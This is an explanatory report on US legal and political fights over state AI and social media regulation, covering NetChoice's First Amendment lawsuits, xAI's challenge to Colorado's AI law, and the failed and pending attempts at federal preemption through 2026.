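*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. NetChoice now invokes this editorial discretion in most of its cases. The Court did not strike down either law, but sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

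NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole and not just its application to particular companies. To win one on First Amendment grounds, a plaintiff must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. *Moody* requires judges to determine first what the law applies to and then which of those applications are unconstitutional. That takes evidence about many different services, including some run by companies that aren't NetChoice members.

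The Court also left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to what users do online, with no editorial judgment from the platform. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked a related question, whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. No other justice answered her, but the question matters a great deal for any claim that AI developers are editors.

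### The personalised-feed case and other defeats

Within months of the *Moody* decision, NetChoice used it to challenge California's SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. NetChoice's *Complaint* (2024) quoted the Supreme Court's description of a curated feed as a "distinctive expressive offering". Chamber of Progress joined two other groups in an amicus brief supporting NetChoice.

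NetChoice mostly lost in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), which held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. The First Amendment is more likely to protect an algorithm the more it carries out human editorial directions, while one that simply gives users what they seem to want is probably not expressive. NetChoice had named six platforms that the law might cover but described how only three of them worked. The court decided that NetChoice could not claim this protection on its members' behalf unless some of them took part individually. The facial challenge failed for lack of similar evidence. The court also let stand a rule that sets minors' accounts to private by default, and found it too early to judge the age checks due in 2027. NetChoice did win on one provision, a default setting that hid the number of likes on a post.

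The ruling exposed a weakness in using a trade association as the plaintiff. Members can normally leave the litigation to the association, but a claim about algorithms may force them to explain how their own systems work. The Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban* (2025) reported that Meta, YouTube and TikTok filed separate suits in November 2025. But in August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rejected Meta's and TikTok's requests for preliminary injunctions.

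The Colorado judge avoided the same problem because the warning-label law imposed one duty on every platform, whatever its algorithm, and a uniform rule is much easier to challenge as a whole.

NetChoice suffered a bigger loss in Ohio, which requires parental consent before children under 16 can open social media accounts. A district court permanently blocked the law in 2025, but in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), two of the three Sixth Circuit judges voted to reverse, writing separately. Judge Eric Clay's lead opinion applied strict scrutiny, the same test Colorado's warnings had failed, and found that the law passed. AM 920 The Answer's *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* quotes him calling parental consent a "marginal burden". The panel also refused to let NetChoice argue on behalf of young users because, according to a summary by the legal blog internetcases,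 the companies' commercial interest in keeping minors engaged conflicts with those users' welfare.

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, one of NetChoice's grant recipients, called the Ohio ruling an "unusual setback" and argued that it was wrong (Calvert, 2026, *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*). NetChoice still wins often. In February 2026 it blocked Virginia's daily time limits on minors' social media use (DLA Piper, 2026). That June, a judge blocked only part of a Nebraska parental-rights law (*Memorandum and Order*, 2026).

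### Are AI developers editors?

All these laws regulate social media or access to it, not the development of AI models. When Foster announced the New York suit, NetChoice's website listed 27 cases, none of which appears to challenge a law on AI developers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the main case of that kind so far, and NetChoice has only voiced support for it.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block SB 24-205, the Colorado law that legislators repealed five weeks later. It claimed among other things that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department made a different argument, that the law violated equal protection by pushing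 companies to take account of race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

In its statement of support, NetChoice relied on *Moody* to argue that every stage of AI development involves "subjective, protected editorial judgments". It argued that a law requiring outputs to fit a state's idea of fairness therefore compels speech and must survive strict scrutiny.

NetChoice's argument goes well beyond what *Moody* decided. It is most plausible for a chatbot such as xAI's Grok, whose developer chooses how it should talk about politics. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, those human directions would count in the developer's favour. The argument is much less plausible for software that scores job applicants or borrowers, whose output feeds into decisions that discrimination law already governs. SB 24-205 mainly addressed those decisions, so the argument NetChoice used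 against it fits rather badly.

Rules that make developers write reports may be more vulnerable. In an earlier case over California's online code for children, which the Colorado judge discussed at length, the Ninth Circuit let NetChoice challenge a reporting duty in full. The duty required every covered business to give its opinion on whether children might encounter harmful content, and the court thought this raised the same First Amendment problem each time. An AI law that makes every developer assess its models' risks has a similar structure. A state could reply that a report on biased lending or cyberattacks is not an opinion about lawful speech. That seems a real difference, though no court has yet ruled on it.

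NetChoice's other argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from burdening interstate trade too heavily. Courts infer it from the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over that trade. NetChoice objected that SB 24-205 reached developers with no presence in Colorado if their systems affected a single resident, and that 50 such laws would create a patchwork of conflicting rules.

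The Supreme Court made this kind of argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. A state can usually set terms for what companies sell to its residents, and SB 24-205 covered developers that did business in Colorado. High compliance costs alone do not make a law unconstitutional, although the cost of differing state laws is a serious policy concern, and Polis and Weiser had themselves warned about a "state-by-state patchwork".

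Colorado has not yet answered xAI's or NetChoice's argument in court, and no judge has ruled on either. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement in xAI's lawsuit that stops Weiser from enforcing SB 24-205 or its replacement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules.

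## The push for federal preemption

Lawsuits deal with one state at a time, but a federal statute could have displaced most state AI rules at once, including Colorado's AI law and SB 53. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have nearly done this.

### The ten-year moratorium

The ban was section 43201 of H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that President Donald Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law, including laws already passed, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the text in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. The House exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology.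 States could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but Colorado could not have enforced its rules on high-risk AI.

Republicans were moving the package through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. Every provision must affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws alone does not. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to BEAD, a federal programme that funds broadband in poorly served areas. A state that took any of the new money risked losing its whole share of BEAD's $42.5bn as well as its AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, accepted this version. Cruz later specified that states could still pass "tech-neutral laws",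 such as broad consumer protection.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that companies largely left the lobbying to trade associations. In a letter to the Senate, NetChoice asked for a "temporary pause". It argued that a patchwork of state laws put an impossible compliance burden on companies, especially startups, and that a pause would give the federal government time to develop a national approach. The proposed pause was ten years, a long time in a field where ChatGPT was less than three years old.

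It is not clear whether Chamber of Progress agreed. Kovacevich discussed the proposal on television on 3 June 2025, but the summary of ABC News' *House Republicans propose 10-year ban on state AI regulations in budget bill* (2025) describes only his topic, the impact of having no federal AI rules, and omits his position. The group's record on state bills doesn't settle the question, since it could oppose SB 1047 and still object to barring states from regulating AI for a decade. It also works mainly with Democrats, and dozens of Democrats in Congress opposed the ban.

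Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final round of voting. Blackburn then joined two Democrats and Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill. The amendment passed 99–1 on 1 July, and Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* names Thom Tillis as the only senator to vote against it.

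That margin overstates the opposition. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which supported the moratorium, notes that Cruz himself voted to strip it, and describes the vote as an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the larger package. The moratorium had probably lost its majority anyway. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four of them voting with every Democrat could have removed it. Blackburn and Collins were already sponsoring the amendment, and Rick Scott and Ron Johnson had both expressed doubts about a ten-year moratorium.

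### Testing the patchwork argument

In 2025, the industry often cited the figure of more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in the states that year. The figure is accurate as a count of proposals, but few became law. CCIA counted 1,134 bills, of which 131, about one in nine, were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the bills came from New York, California, Colorado and Illinois, according to the Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*.

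These totals cover a wide range of "AI-related" bills and do not show how many would bind the companies that develop AI models. Of the 2025 California AI bills described earlier, only SB 53 was aimed at developers of frontier models. Model developers therefore probably have to follow far fewer than 131 new laws.

Even a smaller number of laws could cause problems if they conflicted. AI Frontiers, a publication that opposed the moratorium, knew of no clear case where a company could not comply with two states' AI laws at once. It accepted that the combined burden could be costly, particularly for smaller firms. That cost is a reasonable argument for common rules, but it does not justify NetChoice's use of the word "impossible".

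NetChoice also argued that a company operating nationwide is in effect bound by the most restrictive state law. Similarly, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, says he thinks California's and New York's rules would become national ones. If so, companies would mostly follow one or two demanding rulebooks, not 50. People in other states could fairly complain that they had no say in California's rules, but that complaint is about who makes the rules and how strict they are, not about how much they differ between states.

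The cost estimates have a similar weakness. The first four in the table appear in NetChoice's *Congress*, a November 2025 appeal to legislators that draws on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Common Sense Institute (a Colorado think tank) and The App Association, a trade group for app developers. The fifth comes from CCIA.

| Estimate | Origin | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 713,000 jobs and $53.7bn of GDP lost by 2030 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Colorado's 2024 law extended nationwide |
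| 40,000 jobs and $7bn of output lost by 2030 | Common Sense Institute | The same law in Colorado alone |
| 65% of small businesses concerned | Research cited by NetChoice | Fear of litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state laws |
| $109,000 to $375,000 lost per firm each year | The App Association | Regulatory delays at small tech firms in the EU and UK |
| $600bn gained by the federal government through 2035 | CCIA | Mostly tax revenue from faster AI adoption |

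If every state copied Colorado's law, companies would face a nearly uniform standard, so the estimate of 713,000 lost jobs reflects the effect of strict rules rather than differences between state rules. The European figures have the same flaw, because the EU's AI Act applies one set of rules across 27 countries. The two job estimates are also hard to reconcile, since Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population but its estimated job losses equal nearly 6% of the national figure.

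The small-business survey is more relevant, but it records owners' fears rather than their actual costs. CCIA's figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. None of the five measures what any company has spent on complying with differing state AI laws, which would be the most important evidence for the argument. Such data would have been hard to collect in 2025 because Colorado's law, the standard example, had not taken effect.

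Some of the best support for the argument came from Polis, who had signed that law. According to AEI, he backed the moratorium and wanted to suspend state AI laws for several years while Congress wrote a national consumer-protection standard. He is more persuasive than a trade association because he is a Democrat who had tried to make a state law work.

### The case against a ban

Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. Forty state attorneys general warned that it would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws from legislatures of both parties, and 17 Republican governors objected to Congress "burying" such a provision without a proper public debate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes both letters. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), consumer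 and civil-rights groups called the ban's scope "sweeping". Their criticism was fair, because "automated decision systems" could include ordinary software for screening tenants or loan applicants, while the debate focused mostly on frontier models.

In a letter of 23 June, six attorneys general also argued that the patchwork concern was overstated because states regularly work together and build on each other's laws (summarised in Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium*, 2025). NetChoice's own lawsuits offer some support for this, because the four social media warning laws it is fighting share a basic design, though they differ in detail.

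A more serious objection was that Congress had nothing ready to replace the state laws. Preemption usually substitutes a federal rule for state ones, but the moratorium would only have stopped states from enforcing theirs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". NetChoice answered that the pause would give the federal government time to write a national policy. But the provision set no deadline, and companies already protected from state rules for ten years would have had little reason to bargain over a federal standard.

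Blackburn eventually took a similar position. She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy law before it blocked states from acting, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

### The defence bill and the executive order

The second attempt began within five months. On 17 November 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, and Trump endorsed a single federal standard the next day. This timeline comes from *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025), published by the liberal Center for American Progress. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so attaching provisions to it can help them pass when they might fail alone. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans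 needed Democratic votes to pass it.

In November, NetChoice again asked for a temporary pause, this time without giving a length. It now said that states should still be able to protect consumers and children from abuses of AI tools. That addressed Blackburn's complaint from the summer but left unclear which laws would count as consumer protection. Colorado's legislators would have described their law that way, yet NetChoice was citing it as the main reason for a pause.

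More than 250 organisations signed a letter against the plan, according to Demand Progress, the advocacy group that organised the letter. Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill. A draft executive order leaked on 20 November and then apparently stalled, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

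The order relies on powers that the president already had. It directs the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left after paying for broadband construction. Agencies can consider attaching conditions to discretionary grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). The order also directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its governing statute overrides state AI laws.

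The order cannot cancel a state law. As LawAI explained when the draft leaked, Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but a president generally cannot do so by executive order. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The threat to funding matters only to states that want the money, and they can challenge conditions that Congress never authorised. Pressure can still work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its law three weeks after the Justice Department joined xAI's suit, but it is hard to say how much the suit contributed, since Polis and others had wanted changes for two years.

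### NetChoice and the limits of guidance

The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on its policy statement. The agency argued that a law like Colorado's original act could force companies to alter truthful outputs, which would mislead consumers and so conflict with the federal ban on deception. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied on 31 July that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

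NetChoice had applauded the executive order, but the comments it filed the same day made much the same legal point as EPIC's. Patrick Hedger, its director of policy, wrote in NetChoice (2026) that the statement lacked the force of law and that the section of the FTC's statute it relied on contains no express preemption provision. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. Hedger noted that even the Justice Department had avoided preemption arguments in the Colorado case. A company relying on the statement could face federal scrutiny if it complied with state law and have no defence in state court if it did not.

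He mainly asked the FTC for a report urging Congress to pass an express preemption law. He also asked it to protect companies that comply with state law in good faith, and to exempt safety guardrails, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a cyberattack, from its definition of deception. He repeated NetChoice's argument about control from its opposition to SB 1047. The laboratory that trains a model may never learn that a particular app uses it, so he wanted the company that offers the app to the public to make any disclosures.

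The comments also contain a better version of the patchwork argument. Hedger wrote that if attorneys general with opposing politics enforce subjective standards such as fairness, compliance in one state could create liability in another. Such a conflict would be more serious than extra paperwork, but he did not identify two state laws that had produced one.

### From a pause to a floor

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

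This proposal was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium and answered the objection that Congress had no standard ready, but it still drew heavy opposition. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) announced that state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the proposal's preemption clause. SB 53 would have been an obvious target of that clause.

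On 23 July the sponsors introduced a smaller bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act. It covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and required independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic-risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. States would have kept their general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

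Even that limit is now in doubt. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than federal law does. A floor would override weaker or duplicate state rules, but California could still go further than Congress, which the industry had been trying to prevent.

Congress had passed no preemption law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.
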